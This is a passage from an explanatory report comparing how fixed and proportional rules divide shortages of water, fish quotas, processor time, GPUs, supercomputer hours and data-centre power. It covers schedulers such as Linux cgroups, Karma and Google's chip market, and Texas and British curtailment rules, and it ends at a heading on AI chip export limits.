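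The framework keeps fixed amounts for the states rather than adopting the natural-flow formula, but the federal government can change them when it issues new guidelines about every two years. Those guidelines can set annual releases from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 million acre-feet and Lower Basin cuts of up to 3 million. For now, officials will adjust releases to keep Lake Powell above an elevation of 3,510 feet, which protects the dam.

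Nevada and two of its water agencies sued in federal court on August 24 to set aside the framework, and observers expected Arizona to sue the upper states. Negotiations continue. KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan* reports that both basins still consider an agreement possible, and that Utah's governor would prefer a long-term deal to two-year plans.

### Changing the rule after a shortage begins

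In both cases, people chose fixed amounts when they were optimistic about the total, then tried to change the rule after the total fell. By then everyone knew who would lose from a change. New Zealand's fishers wanted compensation for giving up their tonnages, and the Lower Basin wants binding limits upstream before it gives up its volumes. A rule for shortages would have been easier to agree on at the start, when neither side knew which rule would favour it.

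New Zealand could change its rule because one parliament had the power to change it and the government wanted to avoid a large bill. The change took about a year from announcement to law. Amending the Colorado compact would require the agreement of all seven states and Congress, so any state that benefits from the fixed volumes can block a change. A compute cap that a company or government sets for itself is closer to New Zealand's rule, while a treaty between rival countries would be closer to the compact.

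Fisheries and rivers differ from computing in ways that limit the comparison. Fish left in the sea can breed, whereas idle chips produce no new chips. Fishers who hold a share of the catch therefore benefit from restraint, although orange roughy breed too slowly for the benefit to come soon. Reservoirs let the Colorado River states go two decades using more water than the river supplied before the worst cuts arrived, but nobody can store unused processor time, so a shortage of working chips takes effect immediately. Upstream users can take water before it reaches anyone else, while the operator of a cluster can control every user's access.

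Whether the total rises or falls may matter even more. The Colorado's flow and New Zealand's estimates of orange roughy both fell, so fixed amounts protected those who held them and hurt whoever had to supply them. The world's computing capacity is growing quickly, and if that continues, the users under fixed limits will be the ones asking for a percentage of the total instead.

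## How do shared computers divide capacity that changes?

The administrator of a shared computer can switch from fixed amounts to shares by editing a settings file, whereas New Zealand needed an act of Parliament to change its fishing quotas from tonnages to shares. The software can then redivide the computer's capacity many times a second, which makes it practical to lend one user's idle capacity to another and take it back moments later.

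### Weights and ceilings in Linux

Linux, the operating system on most servers, sorts programs into groups and has two main settings for dividing processor time among them. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the official documentation, describes both. The cpu.weight setting is a number from 1 to 10,000, and Linux divides processor time among the groups that have work to do in proportion to their weights. The cpu.max setting is a fixed ceiling, such as 1,600,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds of elapsed time, which is equivalent to 16 cores running constantly.

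Suppose four groups with equal weights share a 64-core machine, and each could keep every core busy. When all four have work, each gets 16 cores. The table shows what one group gets with its weight alone, with its weight and a ceiling of 16 cores, and with its weight and a strict cap of 25% of the working cores.

| Situation | Weight only | With a ceiling of 16 cores | With a strict 25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
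| 64 cores, all groups busy | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 32 cores, all groups busy | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 64 cores, other groups idle | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| 32 cores, other groups idle | 32 | 16 | 8 |

When half the cores fail and every group is busy, the ceiling still allows the group 16 cores, but it gets only 8 because the weights divide the remaining cores. The ceiling limits the group only when the other groups leave enough capacity unused. Linux has no setting for the strict percentage cap, so an administrator would have to rewrite cpu.max whenever the number of working cores changed.

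Weights are work-conserving, meaning that no core stays idle while some group could use it. The ceiling and the strict cap both leave 48 cores idle in the third row. If the administrator only wants to protect the other groups, this wastes the cores, since those groups have nothing to run. If the aim is to limit what the capped group can do, the cores have to stay idle, and a weight would not work because it would let the group use them.

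A weight also doesn't guarantee a fixed share. If the administrator adds a fifth busy group with the same weight, each group's share drops from 25% to 20%, or 12.8 cores. To guarantee 25%, someone has to control the total weight. Heo distinguishes caps, which he calls limits, from entitlements, which he calls allocations.

Linux divides a parent group's share among the groups inside it by weight, so users who can create new groups only inside their own can't get a larger share by splitting. Ten small groups together get what one large group would have had. Under some other rules for dividing a shortage, users can gain by splitting.

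The ceiling limits the total processor time a group can use in each 100-millisecond period. A group with 64 busy threads can use all 64 cores for 25 milliseconds, which exhausts its allowance, and must then wait 75 milliseconds for the next period. The ceiling also doesn't adjust for clock speed. If a power limit slows every core to half speed, a group at its ceiling still gets 16 cores' worth of time but does about half as much work.

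### Lottery scheduling

A scheduler applies weights when it chooses which program runs next. In *Lottery Scheduling*, Waldspurger and Weihl (1994) proposed making this choice by drawing a lottery ticket at random. Suppose X, Y and Z, the users from the earlier shortage, share one processor and hold 50, 30 and 20 tickets.

1. The scheduler counts the tickets of the users who have work to do, here 100.
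2. It draws a random number from 1 to 100.
3. X wins on 1 to 50, Y on 51 to 80 and Z on 81 to 100.
4. The winner runs for one time slice, say 100 milliseconds, and the scheduler draws again.

On average, X, Y and Z get 50%, 30% and 20% of the processor's time. If X has nothing to run, its tickets drop out of the draw, and Y and Z get 60% and 40%. If something else takes half the processor's time, each user gets half as much on average. This works without measuring the total, because the scheduler assigns each time slice as it arrives. A percentage cap on chips does depend on a count of the total, so a miscount would make the cap too high or too low.

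However, the shares are only averages. The standard deviation of Z's share is four percentage points over 100 draws (ten seconds) and 0.4 points over 10,000 draws (about 17 minutes). *Lottery and Stride Scheduling* (Waldspurger, 1995) also describes a version without randomness. Each time a user runs, their counter rises by an amount inversely proportional to their tickets, which is 6 for X, 10 for Y and 15 for Z. The scheduler always picks the user with the lowest counter. By the time all three counters reach 30, X has run five times, Y three times and Z twice.

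Some programs stop before their time slice ends to wait for a disk or a person. If Z uses only 20 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond slice, it gets far less than 20% of the processor even though it wins 20% of the draws. The scheduler corrects this by multiplying the value of Z's tickets by five until Z next wins.

Users can also issue tickets in a currency of their own. Z might back 100 local tickets with its 20 real ones and give 50 to each of two jobs. If Z then issues another 100, each local ticket loses half its value, but the shares held by X and Y don't change.

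### More than one resource

Many systems divide a single resource by max-min fairness, which is the same rule as the equal-awards rule from the claims problem. But a job needs both processors and memory, and a user may have a large share of one and a small share of the other.

Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, extended max-min fairness to several resources. A user's dominant share is the largest fraction they hold of any one resource. The scheduler repeatedly launches a task for the user with the smallest dominant share.

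In the paper's example, two users, A and B, share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is processors. Both users start with nothing allocated, and B goes first.

| Next task goes to | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors used | Memory used |
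|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 GB |
| A | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 | 10 GB |
| A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 | 14 GB |

The processors are now full. A has three tasks and two thirds of the memory, while B has two tasks and two thirds of the processors. If each user were instead capped at half of each resource, and tasks were divisible, A could run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5, so the flexible rule lets both run a third more tasks. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) similarly criticizes selling standard virtual machines, which leave users holding resources that someone else needs.

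When capacity falls, dominant resource fairness can divide the loss unevenly. If three of the nine processors fail and tasks are divisible, A drops from 3 tasks to about 2.6 and B from 2 to about 1.1. If 6 GB of memory fails instead, both users get 2.25 tasks, so A loses and B gains. This happens because the memory A holds is now a larger fraction of the total, so the scheduler gives A fewer tasks, which frees processors for B. Under the five rules for dividing a single resource, no user could gain from a failure.

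### How cluster software combines the rules

Cluster software decides which jobs run on hundreds or thousands of machines. The three systems below combine shares with fixed limits in different ways.

Hadoop YARN, which many companies use for data processing, divides a cluster into queues. With its Capacity Scheduler, an administrator can give a queue 20% of a 1,000-core cluster or an absolute 200 cores. Either number is the minimum the queue can expect when queues compete for capacity, and the queue can use more when others are idle. A separate maximum, also a percentage or an absolute amount, caps the queue's use. If the cluster shrinks until the absolute minimums no longer fit, YARN automatically scales them all down by the same fraction, so fixed entitlements become proportional in a shortage.

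A queue that has lent its cores must wait for the jobs using them to finish before it gets its minimum back, unless the administrator allows YARN to stop running jobs.

Slurm, which manages many of the largest supercomputers, uses shares to set the order in which groups' jobs run. In its older fair-share formula, a group's score is 2^(−U/S), where U is its fraction of recent use and S is its assigned share. A group with a 20% share scores 0.5 if it has used 20%, about 0.71 if it has used 10% and 0.25 if it has used 40%. Past use counts for less over time, so a group that has used more than its share gradually recovers its priority. A low score makes a group wait but does not cap its use, so on an empty cluster the group could run on every machine.

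Slurm administrators cap a group's use with a separate hard limit, either on the number of processors or GPUs it uses at once or on its total processor or GPU time. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) points out that Slurm and Kueue, a job-queueing system for Kubernetes, admit jobs by simple greedy rules that carry no formal performance guarantee.

Kubernetes, which runs containerised software for most large cloud users, sets its basic quotas in absolute amounts. These quotas are caps, so their total can exceed the cluster's capacity. If everyone then wants their full quota, capacity goes to whoever asks first. Lowering a quota does not stop work that is already running. An operator who wants percentages needs extra software to recalculate the limits as machines come and go. The Kueue add-on lets teams borrow each other's unused quota, and Huawei Cloud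 offers dominant resource fairness in its managed Kubernetes service.

### Fairness when demand changes

Lotteries and max-min fairness ignore past use. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) explains that users can therefore end up with very unequal totals even if each division was fair. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three users share 6 units in each of five periods. Two of them have the same average demand, but the one whose demand is spread out gets 10 units in total, while the one whose demand comes in bursts gets 5.

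The Karma system uses credits to track past use. For example, if each user's fair share is 10 units and the operator guarantees half of it, a user can always have 5 units and gets 5 credits each period for leaving the other 5 in a common pool. Borrowing a unit from the pool costs one credit. A user who needs only 3 units can donate the other 2 guaranteed units and earn a credit for each one that somebody borrows. When the pool doesn't have enough for all the borrowers, users with the most credits borrow first. When it has more donated units than users want to borrow, it lends units from the donors with the fewest credits first, which keeps credits balanced.

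Vuppalapati and colleagues tested Karma on a shared memory cache on Amazon's cloud. They used 15 minutes of changing memory demands from 100 randomly chosen customers of Snowflake, a database company. They redivided 1,000 blocks of memory every second and compared Karma with max-min fairness and strict partitioning, which gives every user a fixed 10 blocks.

| Rule | Fastest user's speed relative to the slowest's |
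|---|---|
| Strict partitioning | 7.8 times |
| Max-min fairness | 4.3 times |
| Karma | 1.8 times |

Identical fixed shares produced the least equal results, because users with bursts of demand couldn't use their blocks at quiet times or get more at busy ones. Max-min fairness and Karma both kept about 95% of the memory in use, and max-min fairness served about 40% more requests than strict partitioning. Karma served a similar total, so its extra fairness barely reduced the number of requests served.

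Hoarding didn't help users either. Some simulated users always claimed at least their fair share, whether or not they needed it. Karma would have met 1.17 to 1.6 times as much of their demand if they had reported it truthfully.

The size of these effects probably depends on the resource. Data that didn't fit in the cache had to come from storage that was 50 to 100 times slower, so a user's speed depended heavily on their memory. Moving a training job on and off GPUs every second would be impractical.

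The theory behind Karma is less settled than the experiment. Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that users can't gain by exaggerating their needs, though a user who could foresee everyone else's demands could gain a little by understating their own. But *Credit Fairness* (2026) says that no formal analysis exists for versions of Karma that guarantee part of each user's share, as the tested version did. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* shows that lying can increase a user's allocation by at most 50% under a closely related rule without that guarantee, when there is one resource.

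*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that Karma treats every request as equally valuable. Suppose two teams each request 2 chips today and 2 tomorrow, but the first team has a deadline today and the second has one tomorrow. Because their requests are identical, Karma gives each team 1 chip a day. Both would be better off if the first team had both chips today and the second had both tomorrow. The teams could try to signal this by requesting less on their slow days, but Sivan and colleagues prove that no system of this kind always reaches an efficient result, even when users act strategically.

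### Idle GPUs under fixed quotas

GPU clusters often have long queues and idle chips at the same time. In *DeepShare*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) monitored a university cluster of 219 GPUs for a week. Its operator had divided it into 12 parts with fixed monthly quotas. Researchers submitted most of their jobs in the daytime, used up their group's quota and waited, while GPUs belonging to other groups sat idle. On average, the GPUs ran at 19.8% of their computing capacity. Short jobs typically ran for less than half an hour but waited a median of 47 minutes.

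Quotas caused only part of the low utilisation. The cluster ran jobs in order of arrival, so short jobs waited behind long ones whatever the quotas were. A GPU also counts as mostly idle when a job holds it but barely uses it. *Kant* (2025) describes a cluster that runs finished models for several tenants with quotas. Users held about 93% of its GPUs, and no jobs were waiting. That figure is the share of GPUs assigned to users, so it gives little indication of how heavily they were used.

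*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports 29% utilisation on another cluster over ten days. The median wait was nearly two hours for a single GPU and two days for several. Large jobs need many free GPUs at once, so they would wait longer even without quotas.

Wang and colleagues' scheduler, DeepShare, lets a group borrow idle GPUs, up to twice its quota by default. It stops the borrowed jobs when the owners need their GPUs back, and gives priority to the groups furthest below what they are owed. In the cleanest test of borrowing, the researchers ran the same 50 jobs on 16 GPUs under hard quotas and then with borrowing. Borrowing cut the time to finish all the jobs from 74 to 56 minutes and the average wait from about 12 minutes to 7. When DeepShare also put two jobs on one GPU where they fitted, the average wait fell to 4 minutes, compared with 11.5 when jobs shared GPUs under hard quotas.

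This was a small trial by the people who built the system, but the direction of the result is plausible. Their simulation results warrant more caution. When they replayed the university cluster's jobs under fixed quotas, average waits ranged from 12 to 27 hours depending on the queueing order, whereas users of the real cluster had waited about 75 minutes. The simulated quotas therefore seem much harsher than the real ones, which would exaggerate the benefit of borrowing.

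Lending also weakened the guarantee slightly. In 93% of the scheduler's checks during the 16-GPU trial, groups received at least 95% of what they were owed. They fell below that level mainly when several groups wanted their GPUs at once or just after DeepShare had stopped a borrower's job.

### Google's internal market

Google has replaced fixed quotas with an internal market for much of its AI training. Sivan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, say the market covers several hundred thousand chips. Managers give each team an income of credits, and software bids them for the team. About once a minute, the market sets a price at which the teams' demand equals the supply of chips. Each team gets the number of chips it wants or the number its bid can buy, whichever is lower.

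If X, Y and Z bid 50, 30 and 20 credits for 100 chips, the price is 1 credit per chip and they get 50, 30 and 20 chips. If only 60 chips are available, the price rises to 1.67 credits and they get 30, 18 and 12. Credits therefore divide a shortage proportionally, as long as nobody changes their bid. But users can save credits by waiting for the price to fall, which frees chips for someone with a deadline. Nobody has to adjust the credits when Google adds or removes chips.

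Each business unit has a fixed weight, which sets its total purchasing power. A manager who issues more credits only devalues the unit's own currency, as with tickets in lottery scheduling.

Sivan and colleagues compared the market with a conventional pool of similar size that used the same type of chip. Jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the market and 75% in the conventional pool. The difference was larger for work that managers had prioritised, which occupied about 87% of the chips in the market and 42% in the conventional pool. The other occupied chips ran whatever jobs were available. Google didn't assign teams to the two pools at random, so differences between their users may explain some of the gap.

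The market also made it possible to use chips that Google had been holding in reserve for sudden surges in customer traffic, because the company can take them back in minutes. These reserves, together with new chips that had arrived before their intended owners could use them, added at least 25% to the market's capacity throughout a ten-week period.

In return, teams give up any guarantee of a particular number of chips, and their jobs are interrupted more often than under fixed quotas. Training jobs can usually resume from a saved copy, but the market would be a poor fit for a service that has to answer customers immediately. In about 10% of cases, a team had enough quota overall but couldn't get chips in the location it needed.

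### Fixed hours on public supercomputers

Public supercomputers often use percentages to divide a machine among programmes and fixed amounts to divide each programme's time among projects. On the US Department of Energy's largest machines for open science, such as Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, about 60% of the time usually goes to INCITE, a programme for large research projects. Another 20% goes to projects that serve the department's own priorities, and laboratory directors allocate the remaining 20%. Each project receives a fixed number of node-hours, where a node is one of the thousands of computers that make up the machine.

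EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, has a similar arrangement. The EU's share of each machine's time depends on how much of the cost it paid, and individual projects then receive fixed awards.

Suppose a machine is expected to deliver 80 million node-hours in a year. A programme with 60% of the time can award 48 million, perhaps 1.2 million to each of 40 projects. If the machine is out of service for three months, it delivers only 60 million and the programme's share falls to 36 million, but the projects still hold awards for 48 million.

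The average project loses a quarter of its time, but the loss depends on when it planned to run. If half the projects used their full awards before the outage, the other half share the remaining 12 million node-hours and get 50% of what they were awarded. A pro rata cut after the outage would not spread the loss evenly, because the early projects can't return the time they have used. Projects therefore have a reason to run early, which also helps the centre avoid a rush at the end of the year.

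The centre could extend the awards by three months, but the extra 12 million node-hours would come out of the next year's share. It could also refund the hours of jobs that crashed in the outage. A refund restores a project's balance but adds no machine time, so the queue gets longer.

Some centres make the fixed awards more flexible. Oak Ridge has let projects continue after they use up their awards, but at lower priority. Its scheduler treats their jobs as if they had arrived 30 days later, or a year later once a project has used more than 125% of its award. Argonne can take back part of an award from a project that is using it too slowly. Both policies keep the machine busy when some projects use less than expected, but neither helps when the machine delivers too little compute to cover the awards.

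A late machine causes more trouble than an outage, because there may be nothing comparable to run on. Argonne announced Aurora in 2015 for delivery in 2018. After a redesign and further delays, it opened fully to researchers in January 2025. In the last years of the wait, Argonne's users had Polaris, which has 560 nodes compared with Aurora's 10,624. Running without a break, Polaris could deliver about 4.9 million node-hours a year and Aurora about 93 million. Five awards of a million Aurora node-hours each would have taken more than a year on Polaris, even if the nodes had been equally fast. To move such awards from one machine to the other, a centre would need an exchange rate between their node-hours and a rule for deciding which projects had to wait.

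## How are power cuts divided among data centres?

A supercomputer centre that runs short of node-hours can let its queue grow, but power grids store very little electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz (50 in Britain). If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage and can black out a whole region. A grid operator that has run out of reserves therefore has to cut demand quickly.

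With a firm connection, the utility commits to supplying the full contracted power except in an emergency. A customer with an interruptible connection agrees to reduce its use under stated conditions, usually in return for a lower price or an earlier connection. Firm customers can still lose power in an emergency. The Texas Administrative Code defines a loss of load event as one in which firm demand plus minimum reserves exceeds available capacity, forcing the operator to disconnect customers.

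### Three sites and a shortfall

Suppose data centres of 300, 200 and 100 MW, connected in that order, use all of a 600 MW supply. A power station then fails, leaving 450 MW.

| Rule | 300 MW site | 200 MW site | 100 MW site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 225 | 150 | 75 | 450 |
| Newest first | 300 | 150 | 0 | 450 |
| Ceiling of 250 MW per site | 250 | 200 | 100 | 550 |

A pro rata cut reduces each data centre's power by a quarter. A priority rule that cuts the newest data centres first is what engineers call "last in, first out". Both rules balance the grid, but the fixed ceiling affects only the largest site and leaves demand 100 MW above supply.

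A ceiling of 175 MW would work, giving the sites 175, 175 and 100 MW, but it would have to fall to 150 MW if supply fell to 400 MW. Fixed ceilings are better suited to protecting equipment, because the most power a transformer can carry does not depend on how much the power stations produce.

### Investors' risk and the British experience

If supply falls to 450 MW for 200 hours a year, every site loses about 0.6% of its annual electricity under pro rata cuts. If the newest sites are cut first, the oldest site loses nothing, the middle one loses the same 0.6% and the newest loses 2.3%. Lenders to the newest site would then probably want a higher return or a promise of compensation.

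Pro rata creates a different problem for investors because each new site reduces the existing sites' shares. If a fourth site of 150 MW connects and only 450 MW is available in an emergency, each site gets 60% of its demand, and the oldest drops from 225 to 180 MW. Under newest first, the three original sites would still get 300, 150 and 0 MW, so an early investor can predict its losses without guessing how many competitors will follow.

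British network operators have used both rules, mostly for wind and solar farms. When the farms produce more than a power line can carry, some have to reduce their output. National Grid Electricity Distribution (NGED) ranks customers by the date they applied to connect, according to its *Active Network Management (ANM)*. NGED says the equipment that limits the farms can also limit sites that consume power, so the company could apply its ranking to data centres.

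A trial called Flexible Plug and Play divided cuts pro rata. It also set an absolute cap, in megawatts, on how much generation could join, which limited dilution and made each generator's proportional share more predictable. *Active Management of Distributed Generation* (2015) reports that generators had signed agreements for about 25 MW. In the three-site example, a 600 MW cap would keep out the fourth site, so a fall in supply to 450 MW could not take any site below 75%.

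*Market FDG Report* (2023) criticises both rules for ignoring which generators would lose least by stopping and which are best placed to relieve the line. UK Power Networks, another operator, found that cutting the newest generators first sometimes increases the total cut, because this rule ignores distance from the substation. If each megawatt cut at the newest wind farm relieves the line by only half a megawatt, the operator must cut twice as much there as at a farm whose output all flows through the line.

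A market could make cuts cheaper by paying whoever will stop for the least money. In a Cambridge working paper, Anaya and Pollitt compare such arrangements with the two British rules, including how each divides the risks of curtailment and investment. Without payment, the customer carries the risk. SSEN, which runs networks in Scotland and southern England, offers some projects an earlier connection if they accept uncompensated cuts. It estimates the likely cuts for them, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how projects not yet connected will behave.

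### Texas's rules for large users

In Texas, the rules apply to data centres directly. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, gives the state's grid operator, ERCOT, several ways to reduce demand. Utility Dive called it a landmark law and described its combination of mandatory cuts and a voluntary programme.

| Users | When they may have to cut | Terms |
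|---|---|---|
| Those connected to high-voltage transmission lines after 2025, except critical industry and gas facilities | When ERCOT has to disconnect firm customers | Mandatory |
| New sites above 75 MW with backup generators that can meet at least half their demand | In an energy emergency, after ERCOT has used most of its market services | Run the generators or cut use |
| Volunteers of at least 75 MW | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Paid, through competitive bids |
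| New sites above 75 MW that share a connection with an existing power station | As regulators decide case by case | A possible condition of approval |

The law requires utilities to be able to cut new users, but sets no rule for dividing a cut among them. It distinguishes between sites mainly by date, exempting those that connected before 2026 from the mandatory provision. This resembles a newest-first rule, but without a ranking among the newer sites. *Texas Senate Bill 6* (Van Winkle, 2025), a presentation by an attorney at the state's utility commission, reports that ERCOT also intended to ask regulators to make data centres beside existing power stations cut before other firm users. In July 2026, the commission approved one such data centre, next to a wind farm. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) reports that the order requires rapid cuts in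 grid emergencies and limits the site's part in paid demand-reduction programmes.

Texas divides cuts between utilities in a way that is closer to pro rata. Under the Texas Utilities Code's *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding*, each utility's share of a cut depends on past seasonal peak demand in its area. If the division were strictly proportional, a utility with 20% of past peak demand would shed 200 MW of a 1,000 MW cut. A utility that has just connected a large data centre could have too small a share until its past peaks include the new demand.

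In June 2026, the commission approved the Batch Zero process for connecting users of 75 MW or more. ERCOT will study many requests together and is due to announce by April 2027 how much firm power each can have over six years, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026). Projects that had already met stricter commitment tests are exempt from this allocation.

Suppose a site wants 300 MW and the study finds only 180 MW of firm capacity. By default, 180 MW becomes an absolute cap on what the site draws from the grid. The site can use up to 300 MW if it has agreed to follow ERCOT's instructions at all times, including instructions to cut its use, or has paired with on-site generators. ERCOT doesn't guarantee the extra 120 MW. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT can use these cuts to relieve local constraints, so a site might lose power even when the state has plenty. Developers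 had to choose by July 10, 2026, about nine months before they would learn how much firm power they had.

Many requests to connect to the Texas grid may never become data centres. The queue at ERCOT, the grid operator, grew from 189 GW in October 2025 to more than 438 GW by June 2026, and data centres made up almost 89% of the June total. Senate Bill 6 discourages exaggerated requests by requiring developers to show that they control a site, commit money, pay at least $100,000 for a study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas.

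By August, the queue had reached 474 GW, and Abbott paused new data-centre connections while the state audited the queue. In September, the commission adopted its connection standards but dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and gave developers longer to start using power. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, describes these changes as a retreat from the March proposal. They probably make it cheaper to keep a speculative request in the queue.

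Data centres can also endanger the grid by disconnecting too abruptly, because supply then exceeds demand. Webb (2026) reports in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* that in July the commission unanimously adopted rules meant to keep data centres online during disturbances and prevent cascading outages.

### Power caps inside a data centre

Some data centres need power caps even when the grid is working normally, because their operators install more servers than the supply could run at full power. Suppose 100 racks can each draw 100 kW, but the building can supply only 8 MW in total. The racks must then average no more than 80 kW each.

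The operator could cap every rack at 80 kW, but this would waste capacity whenever some racks needed less, as a fixed ceiling on processor time does. With a shared cap of 8 MW, busy racks could draw their full 100 kW, and a controller would slow machines only when total power draw approached the limit.

*An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) recommends the same approach within a rack, so that one chip can use power that another leaves unused. The two chips it tested, Nvidia's H100 and Intel's Gaudi 2, supported only per-chip caps at the time.

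The controller also has to decide which jobs to slow. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes Conductor, a program by the company Emerald AI that makes this decision.

1. Before an event, engineers measure how each job's speed changes with power, and label the job by how much it may slow down.
2. When the grid needs a cut, a simulator predicts which changes will save enough power without breaking those limits.
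3. Conductor lowers the chips' power limits, pauses jobs or gives jobs fewer chips. Training jobs save their progress before they pause or change size.

Each job's label allows an average slowdown of 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. Under a policy called Greedy, Conductor slows the most flexible jobs first, which disturbs the fewest users. Under another, Fair, it spreads the slowdown across jobs according to what their labels allow. These policies are versions of the priority and proportional rules, but they divide lost performance instead of megawatts.

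### Why a cut in power is not an equal cut in compute

Suppose cooling, networking and other overheads always take 30% of a site's full power, and computing output is proportional to the remaining power. If p is the power supplied as a fraction of full power, output is (p − 0.3)/0.7 of its normal level. A 25% power cut then reduces output by about 36%, since 0.45/0.7 ≈ 0.64, and a 70% cut reduces it to zero.

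The loss can be much smaller if the operator slows the chips. A chip's power use rises with its speed and with the square of its voltage, and higher speeds need higher voltages. In a common textbook approximation, power is proportional to the cube of speed. After a 25% cut in the site's power, the chips have 64% of their usual power but can run at about 86% of full speed. The approximation is optimistic for deep cuts, because voltage can't keep falling.

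The relation between power and output also determines which division of a shortage preserves more computing. Returning to the three sites with 450 MW, total output as a percentage of normal would be:

| Assumption about the chips | Pro rata | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Output proportional to chip power | 64% | 71% |
| Chip power proportional to speed cubed | 86% | 79% |

With proportional output, newest first does better because the smallest site shuts down completely and no longer spends power on overheads. If operators can slow their chips efficiently, pro rata does better because three sites running slightly slower lose less output than one that stops.

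Measurements on real chips mostly show that moderate power caps reduce speed only slightly. *From Words to Watts* (2023) ran LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, on A100 chips and lowered the cap from 250 to 175 watts. This 30% cut increased the time needed by 6.7%, so output per hour fell by about 6%. A cap of 150 watts, 40% below the original, increased the time by 19.5%. For training, *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (2024) found that well-chosen caps saved considerable energy with little or no loss of speed.

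On newer chips, output can fall sharply once the power cap drops below a certain level. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested Nvidia's Blackwell chips on a single reasoning request. Output was about 48 tokens (pieces of text) a second at caps of 600, 500 and 400 watts. The chips drew only about 420 watts under the two higher caps, so lowering the cap from 600 to 400 watts saved only about 5% of their power. The 400-watt cap didn't slow them because they were waiting for data from memory. But lowering the cap another 25%, to 300 watts, cut output to less than a third. When the same system served four requests a second, it used the least energy per token at the 300-watt cap, so a cap that suits one workload can severely slow another.

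*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) compared H100s and H200s and found that even chips of the same model can perform differently under the same cap. It also notes that limiting a whole server's power would give different results from limiting only its GPUs. Limiting a whole site's power likewise differs from limiting only its chips. If 30% of the site's power is fixed overhead, its chips have to cut their power by 36% to reduce the site's total by 25%.

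### Field tests of flexible computing

In May 2025, Emerald AI tested Conductor on 256 A100 chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Its partners included Oracle, Nvidia, the local utility Salt River Project and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body. The utilities set the requirements. Ten of the fifteen people who wrote up the results worked at Emerald AI.

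The main tests took place on May 1 and 3, at times of peak demand on two local grids. Each time, the cluster met the requirement to reduce its power over 15 minutes to 25% below its average, stay there for three hours and return gradually without exceeding its earlier level. In a re-enactment of a 2020 emergency in California, it also cut power by 15% and then by another 10 percentage points.

Colangelo and colleagues ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs and report that no job slowed by more than its label allowed. But the cluster could have lost between 25% and 37.5% of its output, depending on which of the four mixes of work it was running, without any job exceeding its limit. Emerald AI and its partners also chose the jobs and labels themselves, so the test didn't show how many paying customers would accept a 50% slowdown.

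In one mix of jobs, those that allowed no slowdown occupied 14 of the 32 servers. If every server normally draws the same power, the other 18 would have to cut their power use by 44% to reduce the total by a quarter. A data centre that mostly answers live user requests would have less to cut, unless it could send those requests elsewhere.

Lowering chip speeds under the Fair policy gave the best average output, which is consistent with the argument about efficient speeds. Pausing jobs under the Greedy policy affected the fewest jobs. Combining slower chips with some pauses under Fair was the best compromise between high output and few affected jobs. Moderate caps slowed the training of new models more than fine-tuning or running existing ones.

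The measured cut covered only GPU power. If 30% of a site's power were fixed overhead, a 25% cut in GPU power would reduce the site's draw from the grid by only 17.5%. Measuring cuts against past use also gives an operator a reason to inflate its baseline. A site that raises its use from 100 to 110 MW beforehand would draw 82.5 MW after a 25% cut, instead of 75 MW.

Tests have continued since Phoenix. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists a British trial that National Grid reported as a success in March 2026, and a pilot by Silicon Valley Power, Nvidia and Emerald AI in which the utility and a data centre exchange signals. EPRI, Nvidia and Emerald AI are also working on a site called Aurora in Manassas, Virginia. Google has signed agreements for 1 GW of demand response, far more than the Phoenix cluster could test.

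The potential benefit is large if such results hold for whole sites. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that the US grid could accept up to 100 GW of new data centres if they cut their power by about a quarter for up to 200 hours a year. Even at the pessimistic estimate, in which a site loses 36% of its output during a cut, it would lose about 0.8% of its annual computing over 200 hours. A developer who would otherwise wait a year for a firm connection would probably accept that loss.

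## How have limits on AI chip exports been set?

Export rules limit how much foreign buyers can take from a growing supply, unlike power cuts, which divide a reduced one. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports of advanced AI chips need a licence and who gets one. Between January 2025 and November 2026 it issued rules that set a fixed allocation for most countries, a percentage limit on sales to China and a fixed threshold for renting computing power to Chinese companies.

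Crossing one of these limits usually changes how BIS treats an export. Below the limit, BIS may require no licence, presume that it will grant one or decide case by case. Above it, BIS may require a licence or presume that it will refuse one. A buyer below the limit is still not entitled to any chips, and BIS can make exceptions for a buyer above it.

### The two kinds of cap in the AI Diffusion Rule

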